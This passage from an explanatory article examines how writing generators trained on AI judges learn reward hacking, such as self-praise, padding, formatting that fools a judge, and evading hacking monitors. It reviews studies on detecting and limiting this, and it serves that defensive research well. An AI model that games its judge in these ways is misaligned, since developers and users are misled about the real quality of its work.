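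The experts' choices can also be used to test model graders. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compared the same plans, and their majority vote had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus. Goel and colleagues argue that such noisy verdicts are still useful on average. That is reasonable for large gains, but the low agreement is a reason to be careful with improvements of one or two points that only models have confirmed.

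The strongest human preference for a model trained this way comes from medicine. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations of up to 60 messages, in which some patients withheld information or resisted advice. The rubric covered six areas, including diagnosis and communication, with penalties for safety failures. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. They favoured it more often for gathering information (90.7%) than for its treatment plans (75.3%). Liévin and colleagues say the model still needs testing with real patients.

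People also preferred the trained model's work in Motwani and colleagues' experiment with short stories. Training on a judge's scores can therefore produce work that people like better, at least when the developer stops training at the right point. Goel and colleagues could afford expert evaluation only once, after training, so they had to use Claude 4 Sonnet's scores to choose when to stop.

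## When the generator learns to please the judge

Goel and colleagues had to decide when to stop training because a judge's score can keep rising after the work has stopped improving, or while it gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a sudden case in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text in a way that led the judge to mark wrong answers correct. The other models and reward mixes in the same project trained normally.

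### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation between verdicts. Bias is credit or blame for something that doesn't change how good the work is, such as the preferences for length and position described in the section on checking the judge. In these terms, reward hacking is a stage of training in which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

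Suppose a judge adds one point out of ten to any essay that ends by praising its own argument, and its scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. In a single essay, the bonus is hard to distinguish from random variation. Over 1,000 such essays, random variation typically shifts the average score by only about 0.03 points, but the bonus still raises it by a full point. Training therefore makes the ending more common. Random variation doesn't produce a habit like this because it isn't tied to any feature of the essays.

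Better work also raises the score, but it gets harder to produce. A generator can learn fairly early to fix an unclear opening. Answering the shopkeepers' objection with good evidence takes more skill, while adding a sentence of self-praise takes almost none. Once the easy improvements run out, exploiting the judge's bias may be the easiest way left to score higher.

An experiment by Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, shows how grading errors with a pattern differ from those without one. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. By the end of training, this grader accepted 83–85% of a model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised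 individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, which did not help it on new questions.

Training with a real judge taught Llama 3.1 8B to stop giving a kind of correct answer that the judge often rejected. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave slightly low probabilities to correct answers about the capitals of former states. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but at its strictest setting it accepted only answers above 98%. The 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the held-out questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

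These questions have fixed answers, so the damage was easy to measure. A generator trained with an essay judge could presumably learn a similar rule. If the judge marks humour down slightly, the generator may drop jokes altogether, including good ones.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked this process using reward models, the forerunners of today's judges. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but true quality, which they measured with a separate "gold" model, rose and then fell.

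Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to the hardest part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If Sonnet were just a harsher judge, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. But Sonnet is also a model, and it could have become less accurate as the answers changed.

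### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of the work or all the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, with one known bias that they added themselves. One judge scored each answer against its rubric to give a clean score. To create this bias, a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a single chosen feature. The researchers trained the generator on the total and recorded the clean score separately.

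The generator was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The four planted biases rewarded particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. The experiment paired each bias with two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering medical questions, for a total of eight settings.

Hacking appeared in six of them. Wang and colleagues dated its onset to the step at which the biased score had pulled away from the clean one and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on an outside benchmark, IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for medicine.

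| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio helps explain why the generator found some biases much sooner than others. It compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so if 10% of bad answers contained it, about 6% of good ones did. When a feature often appears in good answers, training on those answers also makes the feature more common, and the generator soon starts getting the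 bonus. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training on the clean score suppressed it for hundreds of steps.

The pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. Hacking was absent in only two settings, blessings in the instruction task and the special layout in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare there that the model would have needed much longer to find them by chance.

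Once hacking began, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the special layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with 95–100% for the other three features. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread much faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

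Training with the clean judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every hacked model scored lower than the model trained this way, and all three hacked models trained on instructions scored lower than the untrained model. The two that learned self-praise lost the most, even though they started hacking latest.

Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers, did not detect the damage. The self-praising model from the instruction task scored higher (10.5) than the cleanly trained one (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded some of the same tricks. An outside test is therefore more convincing if a program or a person does the scoring.

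### Which flaw comes first

Developers who train on a real judge don't get to choose its biases, but they may be able to tell which one their generator will exploit first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict this from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The expected number of undeserved rewards a flawed pattern receives per step depends on both how often it appears and how often it fools the judge. Suppose a generator writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. Another that appears in only 0.5% but fools the judge 90% of the time receives about 1.2. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

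Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with whole-number answers. The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and seven models judged its answers against the correct ones. The patterns were 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as meaningless text or a bare assertion of success. The generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs, and was the pattern the generator produced most often in 2.

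They also recorded predictions before training for ten further runs. In six of these, the generator started with two of the patterns, chosen so that one was more common and the other fooled the judge more often. Exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited first in all six. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would prevail in three of them. Where the rule blocked the pattern that had prevailed in an earlier run, another replaced it with a delay of only 10 to 20 steps, so patching a single flaw delayed exploitation only briefly.

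Hacking occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. An accepted trick gets a larger advantage when few other attempts in its group succeed (see the section on training). Here, that advantage was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. The generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three hard runs but the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the empty patterns, which are rare in ordinary accuracy tests.

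The study's main weakness is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. Before planting, the generator produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without planting showed no hacking within 300 steps. In the main runs, about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the generator were empty answers. Exposure also predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, the first pattern later gave way to one that fooled the judge more often.

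The same audit could work for essays, though nobody in this study tried it. A developer would sample a few thousand drafts, count suspicious features such as self-praise or invented statistics, and measure how much the judge's score rises when each feature is added to an otherwise unchanged essay. The developer would then multiply each feature's count by its effect on the score to decide which to fix first.

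### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

One defence is to use a more accurate judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths with judges that had no access to the correct answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the share of one model's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Training with the better judge therefore produced no measurable improvement, whereas training on the correct answers raised the same model's accuracy by about five points.

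Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less often in the end. This is consistent with the case of the accurate but vulnerable judge, because the answers that fooled Wang's judges were fluent, ordinary solutions with a mistake, such as a correct method followed by a wrong final sum. A better judge of ordinary solutions catches more of those mistakes.

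In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence on open-ended questions in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had three leading models from different companies check the verdicts. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied but all three checkers rejected.

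| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was therefore false. The weak judge made three kinds of mistake, each about a third of the total. It passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited a point the answer implied but never stated, or accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones should prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

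A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. The three checkers compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness rose by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

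The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded, so the model learned to include more. All these judgments came from models, and people might have minded the extra length less. Experts preferred the research plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model, but that training had a length limit.

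### Fixes that move the problem

Training a model to answer questions from retrieved documents shows how hard a reward can be to repair. Developers want every sentence supported by the documents, but when they reward this, the safest way for the model to earn the reward is to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), this kind of training raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut their length from 74 words to 14.

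A common remedy is to penalise drift from the original model (a KL penalty). With that penalty, the model's new shortcut was to write less. Penalising copying directly also replaced one problem with another. Every standard method raised the reward, but when two model judges compared whole answers, neither preferred any method's answers to the untrained model's.

Rewarding supported sentences that the model had written itself worked better. The model then copied less and wrote more of these sentences. But the two judges rated its answers only about the same as the untrained model's, so the change mostly prevented harm.

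The drift penalty can also hold back real improvement. In a simplified experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model close to the mixture of sound and unsound answers it had started with. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that using a monitor to penalize hacking directly gave limited protection because models learned to evade the monitor, but that adding easier training problems reduced hacking.

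### Warning signs

Many signs of hacking are easy to count, so a developer can watch for them without another judge:

- Answers get longer while their quality stays level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, recommends tracking the typical length at every stage and setting a firm limit.
- Phrases start to repeat. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story writer on a fixed rubric, its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6. With changing criteria and pairwise comparisons, it fell to 7.5. Stray non-English characters also appeared in some stories.
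- One rewarded feature multiplies. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model that earned a fixed bonus for citing genuine laws went from 3.2 citations per answer to 12.5. Much of the increase was repetition, since it mentioned each relevant law 4.9 times on average, up from 1.2.
- The score jumps suddenly, as in the case at the start of this section. A simple program that searched for the known answer would have exposed that one.

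Subtler changes show up only when someone compares early and late answers. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that makes this comparison using a training run's prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but not the clean score. It proposes what has changed, counts how often the change appears, and narrows down when it began. The agent found the hacking in all six CHERRL runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run contained one planted bias, so a real run, with several at once, would probably be harder to diagnose.

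Averages can look normal while a whole category of work gets worse. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model trained by a strict judge refused about as many questions overall as one trained with random rejections of the same strictness, but its refusals were concentrated in the categories the judge doubted. A developer training an essay editor should therefore separately check humorous essays, personal essays and essays with unpopular conclusions.

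### Catching it in time

The most direct protection is a second judge that never supplies the reward. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to handle long documents, reports frequent hacking in early runs and now uses one judge for training and a larger one for evaluation. It also screens answers for hedging, excessive length and odd symbols. An answer that fails the screen earns no reward, even if the judge would have marked it correct.

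A second judge can grade just a sample of the answers. The modest training run in the first section needs 76,800 verdicts over 300 steps. Suppose the second judge costs 20 times as much per verdict, as Sonnet did compared with GPT-4o-mini, and grades 200 answers every 20 steps. Its 3,000 verdicts would cost as much as 60,000 from the first judge. Grading 100 answers each time would halve that cost and still show a large fall in the second judge's scores.

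Both of *MEMENTO*'s judges belong to the Qwen family, so they may share some biases. A judge from another company offers limited help, because judges from different companies often reject the same right answers. Yue and Vance used four judges, each from a different company. When one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial training answers, and the models learned nearly the same refusals from it.

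Only people can reveal a bias that all the available judges share. At a few points in the run, a developer could have teachers compare 50 pairs of essays, each with one from the current generator and one from an earlier version, without telling them which is which. At six minutes a pair, each check takes five hours. If the teachers prefer the new version 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a check this small can detect a collapse in quality but not a slight decline. It makes sense to save these checks for when the two judges start to disagree and for the version the developer plans to use.

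Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* method leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so no single trick raises the score every time. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. When several criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping them together works better. The table shows Sonnet's peak scores for Qwen3-8B and its average scores over the last third of training.

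| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring some criteria (dropout) reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary method at its peak scored ten points higher than the best late result with dropout, so stopping at the right time helped more than changing the rubric, though a developer can do both. The peak scores are slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues identified the peaks afterwards from the same scores.

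The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end, even where the outside panel's score had peaked long before. They propose a signal that needs no second judge. The generator writes some answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how likely the generator would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the generator learns the rubric's criteria. When the likelihood stops rising, training has probably stopped helping.

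In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It compares the generator with a version of itself that is given the rubric, so it presumably can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. A developer who relied on it alone could stop training at the best point by the rubric's criteria and still get padded, less accurate answers.

### Loops without training

Best-of-N and revision don't change the generator's weights, so a bad habit can't build up in the generator from one essay to the next. The judge's bias still affects which draft wins. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on reward models, quality could peak and then fall as they selected from more samples, even without training the generator.

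The formula for best-of-N in the section on selection covers this case too. If quality, bias and noise follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is

gain = m × (variance of quality + covariance of quality and bias) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

where m is how far the best of N lies above the average. The covariance is negative when the features the judge likes tend to make the work worse. If a mild bias has nothing to do with quality, selection still helps, only less. A strong bias towards something harmful can make it backfire.

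Suppose essay quality has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the credit the judge gives for padding has a standard deviation of 20. If the correlation between padding credit and quality is −0.5, their covariance is −0.5 × 8 × 20 = −80. This outweighs the variance in quality, which is 64, so essays with higher scores tend to be worse. Leaving noise aside, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would score 31 points above average, but its quality would be 1.6 points below average. With 64 drafts, the quality of the highest-scoring one would be 2.2 points below average.

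A bias this strong is probably rare among drafts of the same essay. Selection can also only pick from the drafts that an unchanged generator writes, whereas training can make the padding more common at every step. A revision loop is less limited than selection because the generator revises in response to the judge's critiques. If every critique includes a request for more detail, the generator will probably add it, whether or not the essay needs it.

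There is little direct evidence on revision. A judge's bias towards elaborate designs would explain why Rajasekaran preferred web designs from the middle of a run. Kim's tables got worse even without the judge's critiques, so hacking can't be the main cause of that decline.

Loops that rewrite a prompt are closer to training, because the revised instructions carry over to every later task. According to *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), such loops can also raise the judged score while lowering the true one. But the changes are in plain language, so a developer can read the new prompt and delete an instruction to flatter the judge.

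## A working loop for writing

An essay can be grammatical, tidy and on topic and still be bad. A judge of prose has to detect unsupported claims, paragraphs that only reword the previous one, and misplaced details. Language models write fluently almost by default, so a judge that treats fluency as a sign of good thinking will approve nearly everything they write.

An automated judge can even prefer a smooth imitation to strong human writing. In an example from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), a model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version. Ernaux describes the bad food and the resentment at being snubbed. In the model's version, the narrator explains that this was the moment when social class became visible. The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth.

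### How far readers agree

People often call writing like this "AI slop", a loose term for low-quality text that seems machine-written. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what they mean by the term. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven factual errors, and seven repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into seven features that an editor could look for.

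Three professional copy-editors then read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to questions. Each editor decided whether the whole text was slop, then highlighted and labelled the passages that had problems. They agreed on whether a text was slop about as often as they would by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only 36% of texts slop on average. But Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

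The editors agreed much better about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another had highlighted. These percentages include overlap by chance, which is large if editors highlight a lot of text, so they aren't directly comparable with kappa. The editors also agreed well on whether a text had factual problems (0.75 on AC1) and fairly well on whether it said too little for its length (0.55). They agreed poorly on tone (0.24) and on structure (0.15), which covers repetition and formulaic sentences.

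Professionals can't agree on what counts as slop, so it makes more sense for a judge to mark specific passages and name the fault in each than to only answer "Is this slop?" A person can check these marks quickly, and should, because Shaib and colleagues found that even capable reasoning models couldn't reliably find slop. In a pilot with five editors, most disagreements were about what the labels meant and how many passages to mark, so it's probably worth having graders briefly discuss examples before they start.

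### Turning edits into a judge

Expert verdicts on prose are scarce, but editors produce similar evidence in their ordinary work, since a paragraph that a professional has edited to improve it is presumably better than the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 model-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

Each of the 1,000 edited paragraphs in the training set supplied four training examples. In two, the judge had to pick the better version, with the versions shown once in each order. In the other two, it had to score a single version. The best of several judges trained on these examples was based on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

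They tested the judges on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. The table shows how often each system chose the text that people had preferred. The last column shows the results for Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text and isn't designed to measure quality.

| Texts compared | Trained judge | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model writing | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
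| Long texts, human and model | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Model drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, public votes | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | 74.3% | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o chose the model's text in more than nine out of ten comparisons in the first row. The trained judge's score there was near-perfect, but the AI detector did just as well without assessing quality, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise machine prose. The judge's best result is on drafts and edits, the kind of comparison it was trained on. When people had written both texts, it did no better than o3.

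The researchers then used the judge to select revisions. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to follow the editors' procedure of finding a weak phrase, writing a replacement and substituting it. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, the generator produced 20 edited versions, and the system discarded any that the judge scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked the original draft, one of the remaining versions chosen at random, and the one the judge scored highest.

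The edit the judge selected had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Editing alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The writers earned $100 per ten sets, so the 300 rankings cost about $3,000.

Across all the pairs, the writers preferred the text with the higher score 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. The median expert edit raised the score by 0.2 points, so this judge's scores can't reliably show whether a single edit helped. A loop should make several edits before having the judge score the text again.

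The generator's prompt also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompts of about 30 words with prompts of 150 to 200 words that supplied detailed content. With short prompts, the models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6. With detailed ones, the newest models reached about 7.0, while graduate writing students working from the same details reached 8.6. The students' lead is partly due to the judge's training, because the researchers had retrained it on passages by award-winning authors, which were assigned a score of 10, and by published students, which were assigned 7.5. This doesn't affect the comparison between short and detailed prompts. A generator given the student's own facts and examples needs fewer generalities to fill space.

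### Judging stories

A judge could simply be recognising machine prose, so one solution is to test it only on human writing. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where members answer a shared prompt and readers vote on the results. They paired stories written for the same prompt and kept only pairs in which the winner had clearly more votes despite being posted later. Winners also tended to be longer, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

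The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. Small open models did so 56–60% of the time. After training on the forum's votes, models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 78%. A small judge trained on pairs that weren't balanced for length levelled off at only 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

Votes reflect the voters' taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a surprising twist, a joke or clever wordplay. A judge that has learned to prefer these features may be useful for short entertainment but a poor choice for an essay about traffic.

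The trained judge also agreed with readers less often on stories written by models. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the judge pick the best and the worst. In an online study, 46 readers compared the two and preferred the judge's best pick only 56.4% of the time. Some of the fall from 78% is probably due to differences between individual readers, since a vote count averages many people's opinions. But a developer who uses such a judge for best-of-N would be choosing among this kind of text, where readers only slightly preferred even the judge's best pick to its worst.

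Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a judge that explains its choice. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. The screenwriters gave only their verdicts, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasoning. Gemini analysed each pair in both orders, and the team kept its analysis only if it chose the screenwriters' favourite both times, which left about 1,400 pairs. The team first trained the judge to imitate these analyses. They then trained it on the remaining pairs, and on other pairs where several leading models agreed, by rewarding correct verdicts.

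The table shows how often different judges agreed with screenwriters on 500 other pairs.

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained to give a score without reasons | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Trained to imitate the analyses | 63.1% |
| The same judge after practice | 68.3% |

Giving reasons seems to help here, whereas in *LitBench* it lowered the accuracy of trained judges to 72%. The difference may come from training, since the *LitBench* judges only learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, while Alibaba's judge was also rewarded for correct verdicts in further training. The judge that gave no reasons may also have scored low more from a lack of data than from the lack of reasons, since a similar judge did well in *LitBench* with ten times as many human-labelled pairs.

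The judge was accurate enough to train a model to write better stories. The team used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model, then had people compare that model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. People preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting model's in 17.5%. The rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of comparisons with a model trained the same way on the score-only judge.

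### Fitting a rubric to expert writing

Published work is another source of expert judgment, and it requires no new labels. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's research division, tested whether a judge would prefer an author's original section to a model's replacement. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer-science papers, and a model wrote a new version of about the same length based on the rest of the paper.

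Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge, and the judges saw every pair of sections in both orders. They preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. With a rubric written specially for each section, they preferred the model's section every time.

The rubrics caused this by listing the claims, methods and results that a good section had to mention. A model can satisfy such a list by turning an introduction into a summary of the whole paper. An experienced author leaves most of those details for later sections, and the rubrics deducted marks for each omission.

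Meta's researchers didn't correct the rubrics by hand. They had a model improve the instructions for writing them:

1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and follows the current instructions to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria.
2. A judge scores the author's section and the model's replacement from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program calculates the weighted averages and reduces the score of any section that is much too long or too short.
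3. The program subtracts the model's score from the author's. A negative result means that the judge preferred the model.
4. Another model looks at the worst results and the judge's brief reasons, then rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the author's favour. A length limit stops it from simply adding rules.
5. After seven rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

This took only 32 sections from eight papers, with 20 sections from five other papers as a check. On those 20, the average gap went from −4.2 to +2.76 by the fifth round. Most of the change came from the scores for the model's sections, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while scores for the authors' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

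The new instructions give the most weight to staying within the section's purpose, and treat leaving things out as a sign of good judgment. They tell the rubric writer to penalise a related-work section severely if it mentions the paper's own method. Some of the rules go too far, such as the one that takes marks off an abstract for giving exact results, which many good abstracts do once or twice.

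Rules like that are a predictable risk of the method, because any criterion that separates human writing from model writing widens the gap between their scores, whether or not it relates to quality. The researchers told the model to look for differences in quality and ignore superficial signs. They also checked whether the gap was larger for better papers. Human-written sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers, 0.95 in average ones and 0.37 in poor ones. This is the pattern to expect if the rubrics measure quality, but the ratings of how well the papers were written came from Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model that had also served as the judge in fitting the rubrics.

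### What training on the new rubrics achieved

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, the 27B model's score on the first set of rubrics rose to 11.0, on a scale where the papers' original sections score 10. But its score on a second set, aimed at the faults that remained, fell from 10.4 to 7.0, because it had learned to satisfy some criteria at the expense of others. The researchers used both sets in a further round of training and kept a third for evaluation only.

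The table shows the final results, with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The paper ranks each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained model first with 9.6, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The two are tied on the rubrics not used in training, but the improvement there from 8.4 to 9.6 is still substantial for a fairly small model. The second set is puzzling because most models, including Qwen before any training, score higher than the authors on it, so it doesn't identify expert writing under this judge.

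The researchers repeated the experiment with continuations of novels and sections of Wikipedia articles. Many of the novels in the tests were by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. The trained model's score on the novels rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the best commercial model's 6.8. On Wikipedia, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Meta attributes the weak Wikipedia result to the Qwen judge or the generator being too weak for that task.

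Counting the words in each sentence revealed a problem that the judge had missed. Training raised the story model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The researchers then multiplied the judge's score by a second score, from a program that compared 12 such features with the author's text. Sentences trained with this combined reward averaged 20 words, and the judge's score stayed at 8.2. Checks like this take very little computation, and a developer can add them to almost any writing loop.

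### What 38 judgments can establish

Human readers made 38 comparisons in the whole study. Meta's researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained versions of Qwen had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which version wrote which section. They preferred the trained version 16 times out of 18. In a similar test with stories, they preferred it 19 times out of 20.

Jason Weston, one of the paper's authors, announced the work in September with the claim that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's news report *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The comparisons support only the much smaller claim that training almost certainly made the model's writing better in these readers' eyes. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trained version's true win rate would be about 65% to 99% for paper sections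 and 75% to nearly 100% for stories.

But no human reader compared the trained model's sections with the human-written originals, or with the work of a stronger model such as Opus 5.5. The claims that it comes close to human writing and beats the commercial models depend only on automated scores. The readers had also designed the method and knew what its rubrics rewarded. Hiding the labels couldn't remove any preference they had for the style they had trained the model to produce.

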